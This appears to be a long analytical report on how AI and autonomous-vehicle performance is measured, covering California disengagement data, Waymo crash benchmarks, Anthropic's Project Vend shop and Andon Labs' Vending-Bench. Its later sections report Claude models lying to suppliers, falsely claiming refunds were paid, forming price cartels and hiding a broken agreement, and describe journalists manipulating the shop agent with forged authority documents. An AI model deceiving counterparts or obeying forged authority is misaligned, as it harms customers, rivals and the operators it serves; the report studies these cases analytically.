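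How a company classifies disengagements can change its figure a lot. Pony.ai, which ranked fifth, reported 27 disengagements in 174,845 miles, or one every 6,476 miles. TechNode found that the company attributed eight of them to reckless driving by other vehicles. If Pony.ai had treated those eight as precautionary and left them out, its figure would have been one every 9,202 miles. Near the bottom of the ranking, Toyota's research institute reported 2,947 disengagements in 1,817 miles, more than one a mile. Toyota and Baidu were probably not counting the same kind of event in the same kind of test.

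Disengagement rates also depend on the purpose of the testing. In a post about its 2018 results, Waymo wrote that it sought out challenging places so its cars could learn from them. It called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing" because each one revealed a problem to fix. A company that tests this way will score worse than one that repeats familiar routes, even if its cars are just as capable.

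By early 2020, Waymo was also saying publicly that its California cars were mostly doing engineering development, including work on a new generation of the system. Its finished releases were carrying passengers in Phoenix, according to statements reproduced in The Robot Report. If so, people were judging the California fleet by how few failures it had, when its purpose was to find them. This is an imperfect example of deployment mismatch, because the metric conflicted with the purpose of the test programme. No one has shown that it conflicted with what the system's training rewarded. Outsiders also could do little to check Waymo's account, since Arizona did not require companies to disclose comparable data.

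The 2019 figures do not show that Waymo's system was weaker than Baidu's. Chance alone could explain the difference, and easier routes for Baidu may have added to it.

### The companies' objections

Waymo said in February 2020 that the disengagement metric offered no relevant insight into its system and did not distinguish it from competitors. A month earlier, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, had called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, and suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead, Claims Journal reports. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he also argued that the metric was leading companies to test in easier places, and that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users. He did see some value in the data, which he called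 "really great" for giving the public a sense of what was going on, according to GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder And CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time For New AV Safety Metric* (2020).

Chris Urmson, chief executive of Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers who feel pressure to keep the rate low may hesitate to switch the system on. The rate would then improve because the company had avoided situations it needed to test.

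All three companies had an interest in how the public read these numbers. Some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion, and Cruise's chief executive claimed autonomous ride-hailing could be a $1 trillion market in the United States alone. Aurora had a disengagement every 95 miles and was moving much of its testing into simulation, so it had a reason to prefer another measure. Waymo had changed its position. In its post about its 2018 results, when it led the ranking, it said a lower rate showed its cars were getting better.

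The objections could be valid despite the companies' self-interest. Waymo and Cruise had both improved on their 2018 figures, so they were not explaining away bad results. But the companies could have done more to make the data useful. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid and others "come across as disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

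### Following one company over time

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its instructions to drivers and its choice of streets probably change less from year to year than they differ between companies. The Robot Report published the figures for this kind of comparison, but warned that a company could have become more or less cautious without outsiders knowing.

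Cruise's miles per disengagement rose from 5,205 in 2018 to 12,221 in 2019, a 2.3-fold increase. On the Poisson assumption, the 95 per cent interval for that increase is about 1.7 to 3.2, so it was very unlikely to be luck. Waymo's figure rose from 11,017 to 13,219, a 1.2-fold increase with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.6, which is compatible with no change. If Cruise kept to similar streets and rules, its figures are reasonable evidence that its system got better.

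That condition often fails. Waymo rejected comparisons over time because it expected its figures to vary with geography, the timing of software releases and other factors unrelated to engineering. Apple's miles per disengagement rose from 1.1 to 118 in the same year that its test driving fell by 90 per cent, from 79,745 miles to 7,544. Such a large change in testing makes the two figures very hard to compare, even though they come from the same company.

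### California replaces the reports

The DMV had told people not to rank companies by these figures in 2020, and repeated the warning in its release of 20 February 2026, which said that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The same release proposed to replace them. On 28 April the department adopted the new rules, which it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the Assembly paper, companies will no longer have to file disengagement reports. They will instead report:

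- system failures that lead a test driver to take over
- immobilisations, where a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue without a human driving or retrieving it
- hard braking, for cars under testing permits only
- total miles travelled
- crashes, in the format the federal government uses

These duties, except the one on braking, apply to deployment permits as well as testing permits, and they vary somewhat by type of operation. Police officers can also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours.

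The starting dates are less clear. The DMV announced that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months, but gave no date for the new data reports. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the police notices start on 1 July 2026. The Assembly paper says 1 January, but that is almost four months before the DMV adopted the rules. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* confirms 1 July for the related emergency-response provisions.

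The new measures should reduce the problem of counting rules. Hard braking, for example, is defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A takeover prompted by another driver's recklessness would presumably no longer count, since no system failed. But routes still affect the results, because a fleet that works mainly on 25-mile-an-hour city streets will have few braking events to report, regardless of how its cars brake.

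Immobilisation counts include failures that disengagement reports missed, because those reports did not cover commercial services. Crash counts can miss them too, since a stationary car may block a street without being in a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one call from the city's dispatchers was on hold for 53 minutes.

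### Crash rates on matched roads

Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers on similar roads, are a more useful measure of safety. A crash is closer to what the public cares about than a test driver's decision to take over. The comparison still needs adjusting for where and when the cars drive, because robotaxis go where passengers want them.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, set out a method for this. They divide driving into slices, such as small areas of a city or periods of the day, and calculate the human crash rate in each. They then average those rates, weighting each slice by the robotaxi fleet's mileage:

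benchmark = sum of (fleet miles in slice × human crash rate in slice) ÷ total fleet miles

The result is a standardised rate for human drivers, calculated on the fleet's own mix of places or times.

In the San Francisco figures for time of day, a relative crash rate of 1.25 for a period means that human drivers have 25 per cent more police-reported crashes per mile during that period than on average.

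| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighted by the human shares, the crash rates add up to about 1.00, as expected. Weighted by Waymo's shares, they add up to about 1.08, mostly because Waymo drives so much in the evening and at night. Chen and colleagues, presumably working from unrounded figures, put the increase at 7 per cent. For other kinds of crash, the effect of adjusting for time of day ranged from a 2 per cent decrease to a 16 per cent increase.

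Location made a bigger difference. Chen and colleagues divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighted them by 21.9 million miles of driverless Waymo travel. In San Francisco, this raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes by 38 per cent, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. Across all levels of severity, the adjustment raised the benchmark by 10 to 47 per cent in San Francisco and by 12 to 20 per cent in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7 per cent decrease to a 34 per cent increase.

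Everyone who wrote the study worked for Waymo, and a higher benchmark makes the company look better, but the method doesn't always raise the benchmark. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset neighbourhood, where human drivers crash less, and the adjustment lowered the benchmark there. It made almost no difference in Chandler, Arizona, where an earlier Waymo fleet operated.

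The 2024 study had to adjust for place and time separately, and its time-of-day data came from 2016 and from San Francisco alone. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used a new source of human mileage data to fill this gap. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) summarises the results of matching on location, day of the week and time of day together. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 am were 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times the average at weekends. Those hours account for only 1.5 per cent of human driving, so an ordinary average hides their higher crash rates, and Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected from the matched benchmark, and the hours between 8 pm and 4 am accounted for 189 of that difference.

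Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. The second reduction is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three when the benchmark predicted about 58. Three is an even smaller count than Baidu's six, but the small count matters less here because the gap from the benchmark is so wide. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the Poisson interval for the 95 per cent reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent.

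### An outside check, and the limits of company data

Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar conclusion with a simpler benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher (4 per cent in the institute's news release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*), but the sample there was small.

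The San Francisco result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's rate of 1.56 crashes per million miles is 35 per cent lower than the human rate of 2.40 that Teoh and colleagues used for the urban area. Chen and colleagues' unadjusted human rate for San Francisco County is 5.86, probably higher in part because the urban area includes quieter suburbs. Waymo's rate would be 73 per cent lower than that, and 81 per cent lower than the location-adjusted rate of 8.08. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and count crashes slightly differently, but it shows why Lin and colleagues would want such conditions written into an "evaluation contract".

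The Waymo studies and the IIHS study all rely on company data. Waymo supplies its own mileage, and companies write the crash descriptions they file with the federal government. Those filings include many incidents too minor for a human driver to report, so Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and excluded 577 of 736 incidents as not worth reporting to the police. They acknowledge that this was subjective, and nearly all the descriptions were partly redacted. As a check, they compared their decisions with records of police involvement, which was recorded in 68 per cent of the crashes they judged reportable and 16 per cent of the rest.

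*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the same kind of filing and found that the written descriptions can omit facts recorded in the structured data. Of 112 crashes in which the structured data recorded an airbag deployment, the model labelled 20 as not reportable because the description never mentioned the deployment. The model's labels also tended to follow the company's account of who hit whom. Among 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other party, the model identified only seven.

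Injury comparisons have a further bias, because a driverless car often has nobody inside to be hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often self-driving and human crashes injure someone. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but this part of the difference is not evidence of how well the car drives.

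Crash rates also can't yet replace the old ranking of companies. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a crash rate, so they could compare Waymo with human drivers but not with Cruise. Jang compares the types of crash each group has, which doesn't require mileage and so covers every company, but can't show which crashes more often. California's new requirement to report miles travelled could supply the missing figures for that state, although a fair ranking would also require data on where and when each company drove those miles.

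## A language model running a shop for profit

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had trained the model to be helpful. Unlike in the case of the self-driving fleets, the developer itself suggested that the metric conflicted with what training had rewarded.

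Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, and nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius. According to its written instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, was supposed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions therefore included the metric from the start. But instructing a model to pursue a goal is different from rewarding it for that goal in training, and Anthropic had not trained the model to run a shop.

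### Phase one: a month of losses

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also keep notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Its email tool was simulated. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and also supplied staff to restock the fridge for an hourly fee.

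In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they built the first version of this set-up in about three days, mostly by reusing code from Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business. They expected Claudius to study which snacks sold and try new ones, and had not designed it to take orders. But employees began asking for unusual goods on Slack, and most of the activity soon came from these requests. The set-up, like the model's training, was therefore poorly suited to the work.

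Claudius's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770, according to Inc., a loss of about 23 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the chart of these losses covers 13 March to 17 April 2025. The steepest drop came from metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It had bought a large number after an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed, and it quoted prices without looking up the cost.

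It also gave discounts to people who asked for them on Slack, let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

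Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service when an employee suggested it, and refused orders for sensitive items. Even so, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

### Too helpful, or badly equipped?

Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. An assistant usually does well by giving people what they ask for, but a shopkeeper has to refuse requests that would lose the business money. If this is right, it is a case of deployment mismatch, because Claude was trained to satisfy users and judged on profit. Petersson gave Latent Space a similar account. He had wanted Claudius to behave like an entrepreneur, who might stock an item once five other people had asked for it, but it fetched whatever anyone requested.

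The rival explanation is that Claudius lacked the right tools, which would make this mainly a case of bad configuration. Anthropic thought it very likely that many of the mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding, the prompts and software around a model. Claudius had no customer database, its search tools were limited, and it had trouble remembering what it had learned. The Decoder interpreted Anthropic as blaming most of the failures on limited tools and support.

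The errors are mixed evidence for the helpfulness explanation. The discounts fit it best. One employee questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff when they made up 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed as readily as it had agreed to the discounts, announced that it would abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. But poor memory could also explain why it resumed the discounts, and Claudius could have sold the cubes below cost because it did not have the cost in view.

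Other errors don't fit the helpfulness explanation. An agent that was too eager to please would have accepted the Irn-Bru order, which would also have made $85. It would probably also have cut the price of its $3 Coke Zero when a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to it, but Claudius didn't. Helpfulness doesn't explain the invented Venmo account either. On 31 March, Claudius also reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off. These errors suggest that the model was unreliable over long periods of work.

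The customers also made the job harder. In *Project Vend*, a short commentary on the experiment, Willison wrote that when he read about the set-up, he first wondered whether Anthropic's staff could resist tricking the machine. Many tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. An ordinary office shop would presumably face fewer such attempts. Because of this difference in task mix, the losses are weak evidence of how Claudius would have done with ordinary customers.

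Anthropic had some reason to like the helpfulness explanation, because being too helpful is a flattering fault for an assistant. But it offered the explanation only as speculation, alongside a long list of the model's plain mistakes, and did not test it.

### Phase two: new models, tools and procedures

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) described what happened after Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the set-up. The main changes addressed problems from the first phase.

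| Change | Problem in phase one |
|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 | General mistakes and unreliability |
| A database of customers, suppliers and orders | Losing track of earlier dealings |
| Purchase costs always visible in the inventory system | Selling below cost |
| A web browser and deeper online research | Poor information on prices and suppliers |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Customers who might not pay |
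| Required checks on price and delivery time | Quoting low prices without research |
| A manager agent with targets | Discounts and free items |

Anthropic still did not train a model to be a shopkeeper, and it added no new defences against manipulation. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely ended as the phase went on, although Anthropic acknowledged that the business could not yet reliably profit from even its most popular items.

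In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, Anthropic prompted it to research both before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic considers these required checks among the changes that mattered most, though it did not measure their effect separately from that of the better research tools they relied on.

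### A manager with sales targets

The manager was a second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius had not been putting the finances first, so Andon Labs prompted the new agent to always prioritize profit. It had a tool for setting targets, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack.

Anthropic gives two examples of targets, selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss. The choice of target matters because Claudius could meet the first by selling everything too cheaply, while the second rules out the errors that had lost the shop money. In one message, the manager praised revenue of $408.75 as 208 per cent of target, set a goal of $15,000 for the quarter, banned margins below 50 per cent and required its own approval for every financial decision. It also miscalculated the revenue still needed to reach the quarterly goal by about $64.

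After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

These substitutions could have cancelled the benefit, because a discount gives up part of the price and a refund gives up all of it. Suppose a shop sells $20 items, and in a month it grants 100 discounts of $5 and 10 full refunds, which cost it $500 plus $200, or $700. If discounts then fall by 80 per cent to 20 and refunds triple to 30, they cost $100 plus $600, which is still $700. Anthropic reports the changes only as ratios, so the shop could have given up more or less money overall than before. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager.

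Backlund told Latent Space that the manager guarded the margins strictly at first. But Claudius would argue that a customer in a difficult situation deserved a discount, and the manager would make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view. Petersson hypothesises that both were still helpful assistants despite their prompts, and drifted back to that behaviour as their conversation filled their context windows. They sometimes exchanged messages all night and ended up talking about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic adds that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. More forceful prompting later fixed some of these problems.

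The experiment can't isolate the effect of the targets because Anthropic does not report a period in which Claudius had targets without a manager, or a manager without targets. The results do show that an agent with a sales target and the power to refuse can still approve most of the requests for concessions it receives.

### Both set-ups in one newsroom

A test at the Wall Street Journal came closer to a fair comparison, because both versions faced the same customers. To Vima republished the account by Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine. In November 2025, the newsroom first received the older version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. Claudius followed its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced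 a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave both away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager. The new version refused price cuts and special orders for a while. Then a journalist produced forged documents in which a board of directors suspended the manager's authority and ended all sales for profit. Claudius passed these to the manager, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

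The newer version may have been harder to manipulate, but we can't tell from this test by how much. The journalists had a week's practice before they used it, which would make it look easier to manipulate. The model and the manager also changed at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. And because the journalists were trying to break the shop, the result is little evidence of how it would do with ordinary customers.

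The newsroom's most damaging tricks, the fake rule and the forged documents, were claims of authority, unlike the pleas for discounts at Anthropic. Helpfulness training could be to blame here too, because an assistant normally takes instructions from the person it is talking to, while a shop's customers have no right to set its prices. But an agent without that training could also fail to recognise a forgery. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals after its context window filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that Anthropic's customers use.

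### What the improvement can and can't show

Phase two combined changes to the model, the tools and the procedures, so it is unclear which of them ended most of the loss-making weeks. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases, since it kept altering the set-up throughout. It also mentions two changes unrelated to Claudius's ability: employees had grown tired of pressing for deals, and Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn a profit on tungsten cubes.

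By December, Anthropic was putting more weight on the training explanation. It suspected that many of the agents' problems came from being trained to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The manager's leniency fits this explanation, since it persisted despite newer models, better tools and explicit targets. But the manager often heard only Claudius's side of a dispute, and some of the customers may have deserved their refunds. No human ran the same shop, so nobody knows how many of those requests a sensible manager would have approved. METR had maintainers judge human-written code to provide this kind of baseline.

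Some other failures in phase two look more like ignorance than kindness. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The phase-two models also had no shopkeeping training, yet they made a profit in ordinary trade, so training as a helpful assistant did not make a profitable shop impossible. If there was a mismatch, some combination of better models, tools, procedures and customers was enough to overcome it.

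Later reports are more favourable. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that with the latest models, Claudius is better at avoiding low quotes and needs the manager less for that. Petersson connects the change in behaviour to newer training methods based on reinforcement learning. But the newer models are also more capable in general, so the improvement could come from a change in what training rewards or from that greater capability.

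In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson goes further, saying that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he now doubted humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and his company builds such shops. Anthropic's December report, published about nine months after the first shop opened, still described agents that needed a great deal of human support.

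Lichtenberg also describes a newer Andon Labs agent whose failures had little to do with willingness to please. Roughly 25 journalists at Fortune asked it to obtain supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, even when given a forged letter. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything the night before the conference. Petersson said that such agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred at once.

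### A cleaner experiment

An experimenter would need to run both models with both sets of tools to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tools. The weekly profits below are invented.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | $30 |
| New model | −$10 | $50 |

An operator who saw only the first and last combinations would know that profit rose by $100 a week, but not why. With the other two, the operator can divide the gain between the tools and the model. The new tools add $80 with the old model and $60 with the new one, an average of $70. The new model adds $40 with the old tools and $20 with the new ones, an average of $30. Each improvement adds less once the other is in place, perhaps because both prevent some of the same mistakes.

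Adding the required checks and the manager as separate factors would give 16 combinations. Anthropic had only four machines, and one good or bad week could decide a comparison between them, so most of the runs would have to use simulated customers. Fewer runs with real people, in random order, could then check the results. Testing with real people matters because, as Backlund told Latent Space, humans are "out of distribution" for an agent built around a simulation.

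Testing the training explanation would require varying the training. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers might one day use reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions. An experimenter could take two copies of one model, give the first that training and the second an equal amount of training on unrelated tasks, and have both run the shop with identical tools and prompts. The test requests should include some where pleasing the customer loses money, such as a plea for a discount, and some where it earns money, such as the Irn-Bru order. If willingness to please is the problem, the business training should help mainly with the pleas for discounts. Equal improvement on both kinds of request would suggest that the model had lacked commercial skill more generally.

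## Newer models scored on profit in a simulated business

Andon Labs, which helped run Anthropic's real shop, built a simulated one called Vending-Bench 2. Unlike the real shop, the simulation can give every model the same job for the same length of time. In 2026 Andon Labs published results for a series of Claude models, and some of the highest scorers had lied to suppliers.

### A simulated year with one score

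In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the rules. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. It searches for products, negotiates with suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the season, the weather and the price. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

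Some suppliers try to cheat the model, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model is scored only on how much money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

A model therefore keeps any money it saves by withholding a refund or lying to get a lower price. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the instructions also tell the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance.

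Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. Each model has its own machine at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The models can also email one another. A model's balance in the Arena depends on its rivals, so it can't be compared with a balance earned alone. The Arena also creates an opportunity for price fixing. A model working alone has no competitor to fix prices with, though it can still deceive a supplier or a customer.

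### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, set a record average balance of $8,017.59 in February 2026, Claude World reports. The previous record, by Google's Gemini 3, was $5,478.16. Opus 4.6's balance was still only about 13 per cent of the estimate for a human. It lied to suppliers about quotes from their competitors, and in the Arena it formed a price cartel. Andon Labs reported similar conduct by two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Among the three models, the conduct included lying about having paid refunds and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

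In Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the recent models, and less price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 did "much worse" on Vending-Bench 2 than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", where alignment means roughly how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends.

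Deception returned with Claude Fable 5 in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Working alone, it scored below Opus 4.7, which then held the record.

Opus 5 took the record in late July with an average of $11,182 working alone, about 18 per cent of the human estimate. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both wrongly attach this figure to the competitive test, the Arena. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, Opus 5 finished second there with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with about $3,200.

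| Arena test, 2026 | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, while GPT-5.5 used clean tactics |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Fable 5 proposed all the price-fixing, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
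| July | GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5, which beat Kimi K3 | Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol 2 and Kimi K3 1 |

The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of misconduct, because the models had agreed to keep prices up. Vending Times reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut it. This deceived Kimi K3, but customers presumably paid less. For a real operator, the agreement itself would often be the more serious problem, since price-fixing between competitors is illegal in many countries.

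### What a buyer would miss about Opus 4.8

Most other tests suggest that Opus 4.8 is a stronger model than Opus 4.7, though a buyer who saw only the simulation scores would conclude the opposite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the evaluation report published with the model, found Opus 4.8 better on nearly all of the company's capability tests. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.8 scored 69 per cent on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work, compared with 63 for Opus 4.7.

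The transcripts of the simulated year show how Opus 4.8 lost money. It sent roughly thirty times as much to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". A loss of that size in one of five runs would lower the average by $1,800. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted, and kept its machine stocked, while Opus 4.8's was often mostly empty. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. In the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there even when sales stopped, describing this as "premium positioning".

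These are real failures at running a vending machine, and anyone who wants a model for that job has good reason to consider the low score. But they would also learn from the transcripts that the higher-scoring Opus 4.7 was dishonest, which might rule it out.

### Did better conduct lower the score?

Honesty can cost money in this simulation, which makes it tempting to read Andon Labs' subtitle as cause and effect. A model that won't invent a competing quote has less to bargain with, and Opus 4.8 paid suppliers more. A model that pays every refund it owes will also have less money at the end of the year.

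But most of the failures in the transcripts have little to do with honesty. A model that refuses to lie can still avoid paying swindlers and keep its machine stocked. Less price-fixing can't explain the lower score on Vending-Bench 2 either, because a model working alone has nobody to fix prices with.

The Arena results also suggest that a model can succeed without bad conduct. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) describes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reporting that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics. Altman had an obvious interest in the comparison, but Andon Labs itself found in June that GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5, which proposed all the collusion. These models differ in many other ways, so the results don't show how much profit honesty costs any one of them.

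Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8's memory was part of the problem. Before acting, the model writes out its reasoning, which takes up space in its context window. When the window fills, the software compacts the contents, and the model can lose details it needs later, such as which supplier cheated it.

To investigate, Andon Labs ran Opus 4.8 at two reasoning settings. It did much better at "High" than at "Max", the highest setting, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had more than twice as many context compactions. The benchmark's context limit may have made this worse. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the limit as 69,000 tokens, while Opus 4.8 can accept up to 1 million. If the same limit applied in May, the model had about 7 per cent of the space it could have used.

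Longer reasoning may also cost the model money directly, because the instructions give a price of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts this from the balance, every extra 10 million tokens would lower the final score by $1,000.

Reasoning length does not explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 at High used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 at Max but scored lower. Fable 5 scored below Opus 4.7 at every setting, and its results barely changed from one setting to another.

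A change in training probably explains some of the rest. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems or simulated people who try to cheat or manipulate the model. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, his commentary on Anthropic's document, that Anthropic connects the omission with greater susceptibility to scams.

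Evidence from outside the vending simulation gives this some support. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, but said its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Mowshowitz strongly suspects that the missing training was responsible here too. He disagrees about the safeguards, and considers the model's resistance to such attacks much worse when it operates a computer, even with the safeguards on.

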